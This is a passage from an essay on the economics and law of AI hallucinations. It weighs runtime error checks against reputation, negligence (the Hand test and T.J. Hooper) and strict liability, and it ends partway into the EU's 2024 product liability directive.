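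Such a large gap between leading models suggests that guessing is partly a product choice. The rate can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. According to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on an earlier version of the test. Both companies made these changes while selling to consumers, which counts against the strongest reading of Xing's argument, that a cautious model can't survive in that market. However, OpenAI's rate was higher in November than in September, on a version of the test from which Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions.

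More cautious models sometimes give fewer correct answers. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, 68%, but its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 46, which implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with about 59% right and less than 5% wrong. If declining to answer does no harm, Fable is the better choice only when a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

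The rates are only limited evidence about runtime checks. A developer can train a model to decline more often, which adds little to the cost of each answer, so a low rate doesn't show whether the company also pays for checks after release. The test also doesn't show how many users left because a model declined too often.

### What customers will pay for

Reputation gives providers a reason to prevent errors even when nobody can sue. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models this as a repeated relationship. In each period a user buys a service, and if it hallucinates, the user notices and leaves for good. The hallucination rate falls exponentially with the provider's verification effort, so each further unit of effort prevents fewer errors than the last. Users with more at stake are more averse to hallucinations.

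In practice the penalty is weaker, because users miss many errors and forgive others. Suppose a customer is worth $200 in future profit, users notice half of all harmful errors, and 2% of those who notice one leave. Each harmful error then costs the provider $2 on average. In the earlier example, avoiding that loss justifies paying for the probe but not for the five samples. The loss is the same whether the error cost the user $20 or $20,000, because a customer can take away only their own future business. Reputation therefore works better against frequent, noticeable, minor errors than against rare and very expensive ones.

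A provider also has more reason to pay for error checking when its customers can easily leave. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers rent models, and found that apps commonly used several models at once. New models gained users rapidly, then leveled off within weeks. An app that already uses three models can easily shift its traffic away from an unreliable one. An individual with months of work in one chatbot may find it harder to move.

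Business customers can give a provider a much stronger incentive, because errors in their own work cost them money and they can pay to avoid them. In the example, a firm that loses $100 per error should be willing to pay up to about $2.39 per answer for the five-sample check, which costs the provider $0.05. The provider can then profit from the check without bearing any of the harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a formal model, where a provider invests in safety because it can charge business customers more for access.

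Legal work shows signs of this demand. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, worked with Artificial Analysis on a test of 120 private legal tasks. The test compares each piece of work with its source documents and gives no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This scoring is far harsher than in the benchmarks Kalai and colleagues criticized, and it much more closely reflects how serious a false citation is for a lawyer.

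Customers also pay for more computing per answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* offers Astra for "your hardest projects" and Sol for everyday work, and Astra costs four times as much per token. Customers can also choose how much effort a model puts into a task. In Artificial Analysis' tests, GPT-6 Astra's average cost per task ranged from $0.82 at low effort to $3.26 at maximum. Some buyers will evidently pay four times as much for better results, which isn't far from the sixfold increase that five extra samples would bring.

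A more expensive tier doesn't necessarily guess less. At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's guess rate was 59%, while the cheaper Sol's was 55%. The extra money buys more knowledge and the ability to do harder work, but a customer who wants a model that withholds doubtful answers has to look for that separately.

### Errors that buyers can't see

All of these incentives work only if customers can tell an accurate service from an inaccurate one. Economists call a service a credence good if buyers have trouble verifying its quality or quantity even after buying it. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) puts rented language models in this category and adds that the market increasingly consists of small providers with less reputation to lose. The paper is about providers that overstate how much text they processed, but buyers have the same trouble verifying accuracy.

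In the example, the five-sample check reduces the error rate among answers the user sees from 4% to 1.8%. A buyer would have to verify roughly 900 answers from a checked service and 900 from an unchecked one to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test. A large bank could do this, but a two-person law firm probably couldn't. Buyers can't judge the check well from ordinary use either, because users see every delay and withheld answer but never see the errors it prevented.

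Omissions are especially hard for readers to notice, because the answer may contain nothing suspicious to look up, such as an odd case name. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software, and Artificial Analysis attributed the drop to answers that more often left out key facts.

Published hallucination rates are of limited use to customers. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2% later that day. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found the change in archived copies. OpenAI also lowered the previous model's rate, from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance users would get. Within days, Artificial Analysis published a rate of 51% for Astra. OpenAI's and Artificial Analysis's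 rates measure different things and may both be right, but a law firm can't use either to learn how often the model will invent a case.

Buyers also can't easily confirm that they are getting the service they paid for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a customer might detect a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper, weaker model. Detection is difficult because customers usually see only the answers, and it is harder still if the provider makes the switch at random or only when it doesn't suspect a test. The same problem would arise with checks. A provider could charge for five samples, generate two and keep the difference, and the customer would see an ordinary answer either way. If customers expect this, they won't pay extra for the check, and an honest provider can't recover its cost.

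Better information would not help people who never chose the service. The Munich publishers whom Google's AI Overviews falsely linked to scams could not respond by cancelling a subscription, and the people who read the summaries had little reason to suspect an error. The lawyer who spent hours trying to trace cases that software had invented for another lawyer was not that software's customer. Unless users complain on their behalf or the press takes an interest, the provider's share of such harm, s, is close to zero. When s is zero, the check is not worth running for the provider, however great the harm. This is true even if computing is free, because the provider still loses something with each false alarm.

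## Negligence: when leaving out a check counts as carelessness

Under negligence law, a provider can avoid liability for its errors by running the right check. This can make the check worth buying even for a provider that would otherwise bear almost none of the harm those errors cause.

### The jump in costs below the standard

For the invented assistant whose harmful errors cost $100 each, the medium check gives society the lowest total cost, 11 cents per answer. Suppose a court requires exactly that check and every victim sues. A provider that runs the medium or heavy check then pays only for the check, while one that runs less also pays for the harm.

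| Check on each answer | Cost of check | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Provider's cost if it owes for all harm | Provider's cost if it owes only for errors the medium check would have caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.14 |
| Light | $0.02 | $0.10 | $0.12 | $0.12 | $0.06 |
| Medium (required) | $0.05 | $0.06 | **$0.11** | **$0.05** | **$0.05** |
| Heavy | $0.15 | $0.04 | $0.19 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

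If a careless provider must pay for all the harm, moving from the light check to the medium one cuts its costs from 12 cents to 5. Shavell sets out the general proof and credits it to Brown. A provider gains nothing by spending more than the best level, x*, because its liability is already zero there. If it spends a smaller amount, x, it pays x + p(x)h in total. This is at least x* + p(x*)h, the smallest possible total, and therefore more than x* alone. The provider therefore spends exactly x*.

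Because the jump is large, the provider can still have reason to run the medium check when enforcement is weak. In the example, it prefers that check even if it expects to pay for only a third of the harm. If that share fell below 30%, it would switch to the light check, and below 20% it would run no check.

In practice the jump is usually smaller, because a victim must show that the carelessness caused the loss. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, gives the example of a developer that skipped some safety tests, where the victim must also show that the tests would have prevented the injury. A provider with the light check therefore owes only for the four errors in 10,000 answers that the medium check would have caught. As the last column shows, the medium check is still the cheapest choice, but only by one cent. The provider will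 choose it only if it expects to pay more than 75% of the damages it legally owes.

Victims may find causation easier to prove for a runtime check than for most precautions. If the provider kept the question and still has the same version of the model, an expert can run the missing check and see whether it flags the answer. A multi-sample check is partly random, so the expert would have to repeat it and report how often it flags the answer. Courts also sometimes relax the requirement to prove causation. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 opinion by Guido Calabresi, by then a federal judge, in a drug overdose case. Calabresi allowed a court to infer that a negligent act caused an accident if the act was negligent because it made that kind of accident more likely.

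All this assumes that the court chooses the right standard and that the provider knows what it is. If the court required only the light check, the provider would run only the light check. Uncertainty about the standard can lead the provider to check too much. Suppose it sees a one-in-five chance that a court will find the medium check inadequate. Its expected liability is then 1.2 cents per answer, a fifth of the remaining six cents of harm. It would pay one cent more for a slightly stronger check that was sure to satisfy the court, even if that check prevented only 0.3 cents more harm.

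When a provider meets the standard of care, its users bear the remaining harm. This gives them a reason to check answers themselves, but it leaves the provider with too little reason to limit its activity level, the number of questions it answers.

### The Hand test and the next check

American lawyers often describe reasonable care with a formula from a shipping case. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, carrying flour, broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor and sank. Its attendant had left 21 hours earlier and later made up a story to explain his absence. Federal judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss for leaving the barge unattended.

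Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, found no general rule in earlier cases about absent bargees. He proposed instead to compare three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which:

**B < P × L**

Hand stressed that these quantities vary with time and place. A bargee had to be allowed ashore sometimes, but the harbor was crowded and wartime crews were constantly moving barges. Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

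To compare two checks with this test, P has to be the amount by which the better check reduces the probability of harm. In the earlier example, upgrading from the probe to five samples costs another $0.049 per answer, adds no false alarms and stops errors in another 0.6% of answers. Leaving out the upgrade is therefore negligent if:

$0.049 < 0.006 × h, or h > $8.17

A court that compared the five samples with no check, instead of with the probe, would set the threshold at $2.48 and get some cases wrong. Suppose the average error costs $5. The probe prevents 9 cents of harm per answer and costs about 1 cent. Five samples prevent 12 cents of harm and cost 6 cents, including false alarms, so requiring them looks reasonable if the alternative is no check. But moving from the probe to five samples would cost 4.9 cents to prevent another 3 cents of harm, so a provider that stopped at the probe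 was careful enough.

In the legal research example, however, the average error costs $39, and the upgrade prevents 23 cents of harm per answer for 4.9 cents. Leaving it out is therefore negligent by a wide margin. The negligence rule would change the decision of a provider that used only the probe because it bore just 5% of the harm.

A provider's duty can also grow as computing gets cheaper. If the price of five samples fell by 85%, the upgrade would cost $0.0065 and the threshold would drop from $8.17 to about $1.08. A provider whose errors cost $5 would then be negligent, even if it had changed nothing.

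Juries rarely hear the formula. Grady (2019), in *The American Negligence Rule*, points out that *Carroll Towing* was an admiralty case, which a judge decided without a jury. In ordinary negligence cases, judges tell jurors to ask what a reasonable person would have done. Judges use costs and benefits mainly as a limit, throwing out verdicts that hold a defendant liable for omitting a precaution that wasn't worth its cost. This gives a provider whose errors cost $5 some protection if a jury decides that every answer should get the most expensive check available.

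### When nobody else runs the check

A provider might defend itself by showing that its competitors don't run the check either. Hand rejected this defense in 1932, in *The T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs were towing coal barges in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Most tug companies did not supply radios to their boats. Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, reasoning that an entire trade may be too slow to adopt a useful device and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

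The idea was older than *Carroll Towing*. Hand reviewed a case there from 1843, when a schooner broke adrift in a gale at Provincetown and ran into another ship. The judge held the schooner liable even though its owners had followed the harbor's custom in leaving nobody aboard.

*Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 Washington state decision, is closer to a runtime check because the missing precaution was a test. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, which is rare at that age. The court still found an ophthalmologist negligent as a matter of law for not testing a younger patient, because the test was simple and cheap and the harm was loss of sight. The decision is unusual because courts generally judge doctors by the customs of their profession.

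Industry custom matters more in court when a company falls below it than when a company follows it. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, write that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. Complying with regulations is usually necessary to avoid liability but not sufficient. If most legal research services began checking every case name against a database, a service that didn't would struggle to defend itself against a negligence claim. While few do, a victim has to argue that the check's benefits outweigh its costs, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, and needs evidence of what the check costs and how many errors it catches.

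A single competitor can supply some of that evidence. Crews of other tugs on the same route had radios, heard the forecasts and took shelter, which made it hard to argue that the precaution was impractical. Similarly, if one provider runs five samples at a profit, a plaintiff could cite that in a suit against a rival that runs none.

### Lapses that juries forgive

Grady mainly argues that the Hand test describes only part of what happens in court, because juries often forgive conduct that plainly fails it. He distinguishes two kinds of precaution. A person buys a durable precaution, such as a fire escape or a fence, once and benefits from it for a long time. A nondurable precaution, such as counting the sponges at the end of an operation, has to be repeated at every use.

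People inevitably slip up in the second kind. Even a driver who is as careful as anyone could reasonably expect, and who checks the blind spot thousands of times, will eventually forget. The driver fails the Hand test that time because looking would have taken almost no effort. Grady thinks the law would be wasteful if it demanded perfection, and he sees this as the main justification for letting juries forgive such lapses.

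Grady's examples include surgeons who left sponges in patients, pharmacists who dispensed the wrong drug, and drivers who ran into stopped cars without excuse. In *Minnegren v. Nozar*, a California driver ran a stop sign and hit another car. He admitted causing the collision and told the court he was "only human". The jury found for him, and the appeal court upheld the verdict in 2016. When federal judges decide similar sponge and prescription cases without a jury, they routinely find negligence. Grady relies on reported cases, which are better evidence of what courts allow juries to do than of how often juries do it.

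An automated check is hard to classify as a precaution because it is repeated for every answer, like a driver's glance, but nobody has to remember to do it. Grady treats a device that checks the blind spot automatically as a durable substitute for looking, and the same reasoning fits a runtime check. Once a provider has built the check, it doesn't lapse through inattention, so if it is missing, the reason is usually that managers decided against it.

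Whether a jury has anything to forgive therefore depends on how the error got through:

- **The provider never built a check.** This was a decision about costs, which a court can assess with the Hand test. Juries may forgive missing durable precautions too, but the excuse that everyone slips up is not available.
- **The check ran and missed the error.** A five-sample check that catches 60% of errors misses the other 40% when it works perfectly. If it was the right check with a sensible threshold, the provider was not negligent at all.
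- **An engineer disabled the check by mistake.** This is a human lapse, and a jury might forgive it as it would a pharmacist's.
- **The provider switched the check off to save money, knowing the danger.** Grady found that courts often take a case away from the jury when a defendant deliberately created a large risk. In one of his examples, a supermarket stored heavy shopping carts on top of a freezer that customers used.
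- **A human reviewer approved a flagged answer that was wrong.** Reviewers who see nine false alarms for every real error will sometimes miss the real one, and this is the sort of repeated task that juries are readiest to forgive.

Forgiveness of human lapses could therefore make human review more attractive to a provider than software, even where software catches more errors. But the law can also favor software. Judges seldom use costs and benefits to overturn a verdict against someone who slipped up in a repeated task, so a provider with excellent reviewers may still have to pay for an occasional lapse. A provider that uses an automated check can argue that it bought every safeguard worth its cost.

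Automation also changes the evidence about past errors. Courts usually don't let a jury hear about a surgeon's or pharmacist's earlier mistakes when it decides whether the latest one was negligent. Grady attributes this to the risk that a few unlucky errors could make a better-than-average professional look dangerous. That risk is much smaller for a service that has answered millions of questions, because its error rate is statistically reliable. It is not yet clear whether courts will admit such statistics against AI providers.

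### Care that courts cannot see

A court can enforce a standard only for the care it can observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Nobody can reconstruct this after a crash, so courts can't include it in the standard, and a driver who wants only to avoid liability has no reason to check. Drivers may take care over what a court can observe, such as their speed, and neglect the rest.

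Without records, a runtime check is as hard to observe as a driver's attention, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the provider generated one sample or five. Logs could make the check observable by recording, for each answer, how many samples the provider generated, the check's score, the threshold and what happened to the answer. A victim who sues can demand these records.

Even with complete logs of how often a check ran, a court would still have to decide whether its settings made sense. With five samples, semantic entropy can't exceed 2.32, so a provider could generate all five for every answer, set the threshold at 2.4 and never flag anything. It would pay for the computing but avoid every false alarm, and a court that counted only samples would conclude that the provider was careful. More realistically, a provider might raise the threshold a little whenever users complained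 about withheld answers.

The provider also decides what to record and how long to keep it. It will keep logs if courts count missing ones against it. Otherwise, a provider that checks less than it should is better off without records.

### Reasons to look and reasons not to

To choose the right check, a provider first has to find out how often its answers are wrong and how much harm the errors cause. Whether it benefits from finding out under negligence law depends on how courts treat ignorance. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) examines this question, and *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) compares several versions of the negligence rule.

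The first table shows how much the version matters. Suppose a provider doesn't know whether a harmful error costs $10 or $100, thinks the two equally likely, and could find out for free. If it looks, it can run no check when the error costs $10 and the medium check when it costs $100. If it doesn't look, the light check is best, because the average harm is $55. Looking lowers the total cost to society from 7.5 cents per answer to 6.5 cents. The table shows how looking affects the provider's own costs, assuming that it meets the standard whenever it looks and that a careless provider owes for all the harm.

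| How courts treat a provider that didn't look | Its cost per answer if it doesn't look | Its average cost if it looks | Its gain from looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is negligent whatever check it ran | 7.5¢ | 2.5¢ | 5¢ |
| It must run the check that the true harm calls for | 5¢ | 2.5¢ | 2.5¢ |
| It must run the check that was right given what it knew | 2¢ | 2.5¢ | −0.5¢ |

When courts judge a provider only by what it knew, the provider can save money by staying ignorant. At ten million questions a month, investigating would save society $100,000 but cost the provider $50,000. If courts instead treat ignorance as negligence, the provider gains five times as much from investigating as society does, so it might pay for studies that aren't worth their cost. Courts could avoid this by expecting a provider to know only what was worth finding out.

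Liability insurance further weakens a company's incentive to study its risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a cautious company may prefer to stay ignorant and insure against the average risk, because a study might reveal that it needs expensive precautions. This can happen even if courts treat ignorance as negligence. Their model assumes that courts make no mistakes and that studies give perfect information.

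Runtime checks make the problem worse because they generate information about individual answers. The record of a high entropy score is evidence of care if the provider withheld the answer, but evidence that the provider ignored a warning if it showed the answer anyway. This could discourage even a sensible precaution such as running a new check silently for a month to choose its threshold, since that month would produce a list of doubtful answers that users saw.

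Ramakrishnan considers this a serious defect of liability. A company that studies its risks can cite the work as proof of care, but it also creates evidence that its product causes harm and that it knew. That knowledge can expose it to punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation as punishment. Companies may also choose riskier ways of operating because they leave fewer traces. A developer that offers a model through its own servers can log how people use it. If it instead releases the model for anyone to download, a victim of a cyberattack may never be able to prove which model the attacker used.

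The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested how jurors react to a company that weighed a risk before accepting it. For *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), he gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service invented cases about a car maker whose design had led to burn deaths. In some versions the company had compared the cost of a safer design with the value of the lives it would save, and in others it had not. Participants tended to award higher punitive damages when the company had done the analysis. Awards also tended to be higher when the company had put a higher value on life, even though a higher value makes a company more willing to pay for safety. This was apparently because participants had a larger number to start from.

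This is a problem for the Hand test, under which companies are supposed to do much the same calculation. A memo explaining that five samples weren't worthwhile because the average error cost $5, below the $8.17 threshold, would be economically sound but might still anger a jury. The experiment probably overstates the danger for most AI services, because the participants judged decisions about deaths and did not deliberate as a real jury would. The memo would look much worse in a suit over medical advice than in one over a refund.

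Other research suggests that liability encourages companies to look for problems in their products. In *Medical Device Dangers* (2026), Horvath writes that device makers have reasons to avoid studying their products even when nobody can sue. The main clinical study of a complex device costs $31 million and takes 57 months on average, and a bad result can end the product. Lawsuits counter these incentives by making harm expensive and forcing companies to disclose what they know. Horvath argues that American courts have weakened this effect over the past 25 years by reading a liability shield from 1965 too broadly. His analysis covers court decisions, so it shows a change in the law more directly than a change in how much research companies do.

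Horvath and Ramakrishnan can both be right. Liability gives a company more reason to learn about dangers it can then remove, but also more reason to avoid learning about those it intends to leave in place. Its effect on runtime checks largely depends on whether ignorance is an excuse, and ignorance is a poor excuse when finding out costs little. The two-sample experiment by Kalai and colleagues cost about one ten-thousandth as much as a device study. Measuring the harm done by wrong answers would cost more, because a provider would have to follow up with its users.

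Legislatures could also require a developer that loses a suit to pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. Ramakrishnan suggests this among other changes, but doubts that they would be enough. He concludes that regulators or independent experts need the power to make sure that developers investigate.

### Suing over a model's mistakes

Ramakrishnan still prefers negligence to stricter liability rules for AI developers, mainly because general-purpose models bring large benefits to people who don't pay the developer for them. A developer that had to pay for all the harm but received only part of the benefit might remove useful abilities or make the model refuse too often. A court applying negligence can count those benefits. In the Hand test, they belong in B, along with the correct answers that a check withholds.

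Negligence law leaves a large gap for hallucinations because it mainly protects people against physical injury and property damage, while the typical harm from a hallucination is financial. It requires care to avoid purely financial loss or emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. Air Canada had to pay because the tribunal found that it owed its customer a duty of care as a service provider. A developer with no direct relationship to the victim might owe no duty, even if leaving out a check plainly failed the Hand test. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to cases where a model does something that would be seriously unlawful for a person, such as fraud, or violates clear expectations of safety.

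His second proposal would ease the victim's burden of proof. Victims of a faulty model may struggle to show what the developer did wrong, partly because many independent experts used to work for AI companies or depend on them for access to models. Under a malfunction doctrine, a victim who showed that the model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Courts already allow a similar inference, called *res ipsa loquitur*, when an accident is of a kind that normally happens only through negligence. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

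Ramakrishnan's examples are extreme, such as a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide. An ordinary wrong answer is much weaker evidence of carelessness, because good checks miss some errors. In the first table, a provider with no check makes 20 harmful errors in 10,000 answers, and one with the medium check makes six. If each kind of provider gives half of all answers, 77% of the harmful errors come from providers with no check. If nine-tenths of answers go through the medium check, only 27% do. Inferring negligence from the error alone would then be wrong most of the time, and careful providers would pay for many errors they could not reasonably have prevented.

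A malfunction doctrine makes more sense for errors that a cheap check almost always catches, such as invented case names. If one reaches a user of a legal research service, the service probably didn't check it against a complete database.

The most serious objection to negligence is that courts aren't competent to judge the engineering. Ramakrishnan takes it from Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, who feared that trials over self-driving cars would turn into expensive disputes between experts about obscure technical failures. Ramakrishnan replies that courts don't need to understand the inside of a model, just as they don't need neuroscience to judge a careless driver. They can look at the company's policies, its decision to release the product and its accident rates, as they do with ordinary cars.

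This reply is fairly strong for runtime checks, because a check is separate from the model, it has a price, and an expert can test it without explaining how the model works. But the result of the Hand test can depend heavily on detection rates, which experts may dispute because published scores vary widely. If the five samples caught 70% of errors instead of 60%, the test would require upgrading from the probe when the average error cost more than $4.90. If they caught 50%, the threshold would be $24.50. At $39 per error, the legal research service should upgrade whichever of these rates is right. For a service whose errors cost $10, two honest experts could disagree about whether the provider had been negligent, and the provider could not have known beforehand which one a jury would believe.

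## Strict liability: when the provider pays for every error that does harm

Under strict liability, the two experts' disagreement would be irrelevant in court, because liability wouldn't depend on which check the provider ran, what the check cost or how many errors it catches. The provider would still care about these things, because it would pay for every harmful error the check missed.

### Choosing a check without a court's help

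In the example from the earlier sections, an answer costs one cent to produce and 4% of answers are wrong. Both checks withhold a tenth of the correct answers, and each one withheld costs the provider 10 cents. Suppose that a wrong answer does $10 of harm on average and that every victim claims compensation.

| Check on each answer | Answer and check | False alarms | Harm from missed errors | Total |
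|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.010 | $0 | $0.400 | $0.410 |
| Probe | $0.011 | $0.010 | $0.220 | $0.241 |
| Five samples | $0.060 | $0.010 | $0.160 | **$0.230** |

The last column is the total cost to society, and under strict liability the provider pays all of it. The provider's cheapest choice, here the five-sample check, is therefore also the best for society. A perfectly informed court would require the same check under negligence.

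The rules differ when the court is imperfectly informed. If five samples caught only 50% of errors, they would bring the total to 27 cents, and the provider would save money by keeping the probe. If they caught 70%, the total would be 19 cents. The provider can measure the rate on its own customers' questions, and it has reason to measure honestly because a mistake costs it money.

The same reasoning covers settings that a court can hardly observe. A provider that generated five samples but set the threshold too high to flag anything might look careful under a negligence rule. Under strict liability, it would pay for the samples and for all the harmful errors.

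Strict liability also gives a provider the right incentive to study its own errors. The provider that didn't know whether an error cost $10 or $100 would gain exactly one cent per answer by finding out, which is also what society would gain. This would be true regardless of how courts treated ignorance.

Strict liability also gives providers a reason to adopt new checks. Suppose someone invents a check that costs 10 cents, catches 90% of errors and raises no more false alarms than the others. It would lower the total cost to 16 cents per answer, so a strictly liable provider would save seven cents per answer by adopting it. Under a negligence rule, a provider that already met the standard would spend another four or five cents per answer and gain nothing, at least until a court raised the standard.

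### Prices, use and withdrawn services

Even with five samples, the expected harm is $0.16 per answer. Under negligence, a provider that runs the required check pays for none of that harm, so it can cover its costs by charging about $0.07 per answer. Under strict liability, it runs the same check but also pays for the remaining harm, so it has to charge about $0.23.

The price affects the activity level, which here is the number of answers people buy. Someone who values an answer at 15 cents will buy it for 7 cents and gain 8, but the answer costs society 23 cents in checking and harm, for a net loss of 8 cents. If the price were 23 cents, that person wouldn't buy the answer.

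Suppose people would ask the service ten million questions a month if answers were free, and the value they place on an answer is spread evenly from zero to 50 cents. At a price of 7 cents they ask about 8.6 million questions, and at 23 cents about 5.4 million. The higher price eliminates 3.2 million questions a month that together cost society $256,000 more than they were worth, along with about 51,000 uncaught errors.

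Strict liability has this advantage when users underestimate the risk or when somebody else gets hurt. Users who bear the harm themselves and know the risk will mentally add 16 cents to the 7-cent price, so they ask the same questions under either rule. Strict liability also works less well under a flat monthly fee, because each further question is free to the user. The provider would then have to limit use in some other way, such as a cap on questions.

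The price rise would vary greatly among services. The next table keeps the same assistant and the same checks and changes only the harm.

| Average harm per wrong answer | Best check | Price under negligence | Price under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (casual trivia) | None | $0.010 | $0.014 |
| $5 | Probe | $0.02 | $0.13 |
| $10 | Five samples | $0.07 | $0.23 |
| $39 (legal research) | Five samples | $0.07 | $0.69 |

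A law firm would gladly pay 69 cents for an answer that saves an associate ten minutes. A free assistant that earns three cents per answer from advertising could keep answering trivia, but it would lose an average of ten cents per question on subjects where the average error does $5 of harm. Its provider would probably drop those subjects or move them to a paid version before shutting the assistant down. Withdrawing the answers benefits society if they are worth less than they cost, but harms it if their price doesn't reflect all their benefits.

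### Where strict liability works badly

All these results depend on victims claiming. If only half of them do, the provider expects to pay $5 per error and switches from the five samples to the probe. Negligence can better preserve the incentive to use the five samples, because the provider's costs jump if its checking falls below the standard. If courts charged careless providers for all the harm, the probe would cost this provider 13 cents per answer and the five samples 7 cents. Under strict liability, courts could restore the incentive by doubling the damages for those who do claim, but raising damages doesn't help if the provider can't pay them.

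A user who expects full compensation has no reason to check anything. Suppose users could catch half of the remaining errors by spending five cents' worth of time on each answer. The cheapest arrangement would then be the probe plus the user's check, at 18 cents in total, instead of five samples alone at 23 cents, but strict liability alone won't produce that arrangement. The usual legal solution is to reduce a careless victim's compensation, but then a court has to decide how much checking a reasonable user does, which is the kind of question strict liability was supposed to avoid.

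**Litigation cost.** Each case should be simpler under strict liability, because nobody has to argue about whether the provider checked adequately, and a predictable outcome makes settlement easier. But there are more valid claims, because a careful provider, who would owe nothing under negligence, faces a claim for each of the 1.6% of answers that are wrong and uncaught. These claims average only $10. In the example with ten million possible questions, strict liability is the better rule only if handling a claim costs less than about $3.30. No court could handle claims that cheaply, but a provider might by issuing automatic credits, much as banks refund some kinds of fraud.

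Strict liability can increase harm if it leads people to stop using an AI system, because they will often use something less safe instead. Suppose they turn to an online forum where 5% of answers are wrong and nobody pays for the harm. Each question that moves there adds 34 cents of expected harm and saves only 7 cents in computing and false alarms. In a model of self-driving cars by the economists Dawid and Muehlheusser, stricter liability can likewise hold back sales and slow the overall improvement in safety. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because of a related worry, that developers don't receive all the benefits of their models.

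Dean Ball takes the concern about lost benefits further in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He attributes much of America's growth to software's long freedom from tort suits, and would rather have providers and customers divide the risk by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms. A provider might promise to cover a florist's losses generously and a hospital's much less. This could work well between companies that know what they are buying, but it does less for strangers such as the Munich publishers, who had no contract. Ball would allow contracts to include compensation for third parties, but neither side has much reason to offer it unless the law already gives those third parties a claim.

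### The European Union's new rule

The European Union will soon apply a form of strict liability to software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed that date from 9 December. An assistant released earlier stays under the old rules, although a heavily modified version may count as a new product.

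The directive counts software as a product but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that gives its chatbot away to attract customers doesn't get this exemption, because supply counts as commercial even without payment. A provider may still argue that a wrong answer is false information rather than a fault in the software, and courts will have to decide how far that argument holds for chatbots.

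#### Who pays

The main liability falls on the manufacturer, which can be the company that developed the product or one that puts its own name on it. An airline that offers a chatbot under its own brand could therefore be a manufacturer even if it rents the model. The model's developer could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. The victim can claim the full amount from either company, and the two can then divide the cost between themselves. Neither can use its terms of service to avoid the victim's claim.

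If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative. Distributors become liable if they can't name a responsible company in the EU, or their own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and puts it back on the market also counts as a manufacturer.

Strict liability mostly does not apply to professionals who use AI in their work. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide by an Austrian software maker, gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT. In his view, this does not make her a manufacturer, but she remains liable under the ordinary rules for mistakes in the letters.

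#### Which losses count

Only natural persons can be the injured party, and only for three kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognized harm to mental health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally

Compensation for one of these harms includes the financial losses that follow from it, such as earnings lost through illness. A financial loss on its own doesn't qualify, which excludes most of the chatbot errors described so far.

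| Error | Loss | Within the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| A health assistant gives a wrong dose and the user falls ill | Injury and lost earnings | Yes, if the product was defective |
| An assistant deletes a family's photographs | Private data | Yes, if the product was defective |
| An assistant deletes a company's customer records | Professional data | No |
| An airline's chatbot misstates the refund rules | Money | No |
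| A research tool invents a case and the client loses the suit | Money | No |
| A search summary links a publisher to scams | Reputation | No |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses its agent causes. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for harm to people, but not for lost money. Victims of errors the directive excludes can still sue under national contract or negligence law.

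Only the harm that the directive covers affects the provider's choice of check. Suppose a tenth of the $10 of harm in the example comes from injury or damage to private property and the rest is financial. The directive then adds $1 to what the provider expects to pay per error. That is more than the $0.59 needed to justify the probe, but far less than the $8.17 needed to justify upgrading to five samples.

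#### How the defect test brings reasonableness back

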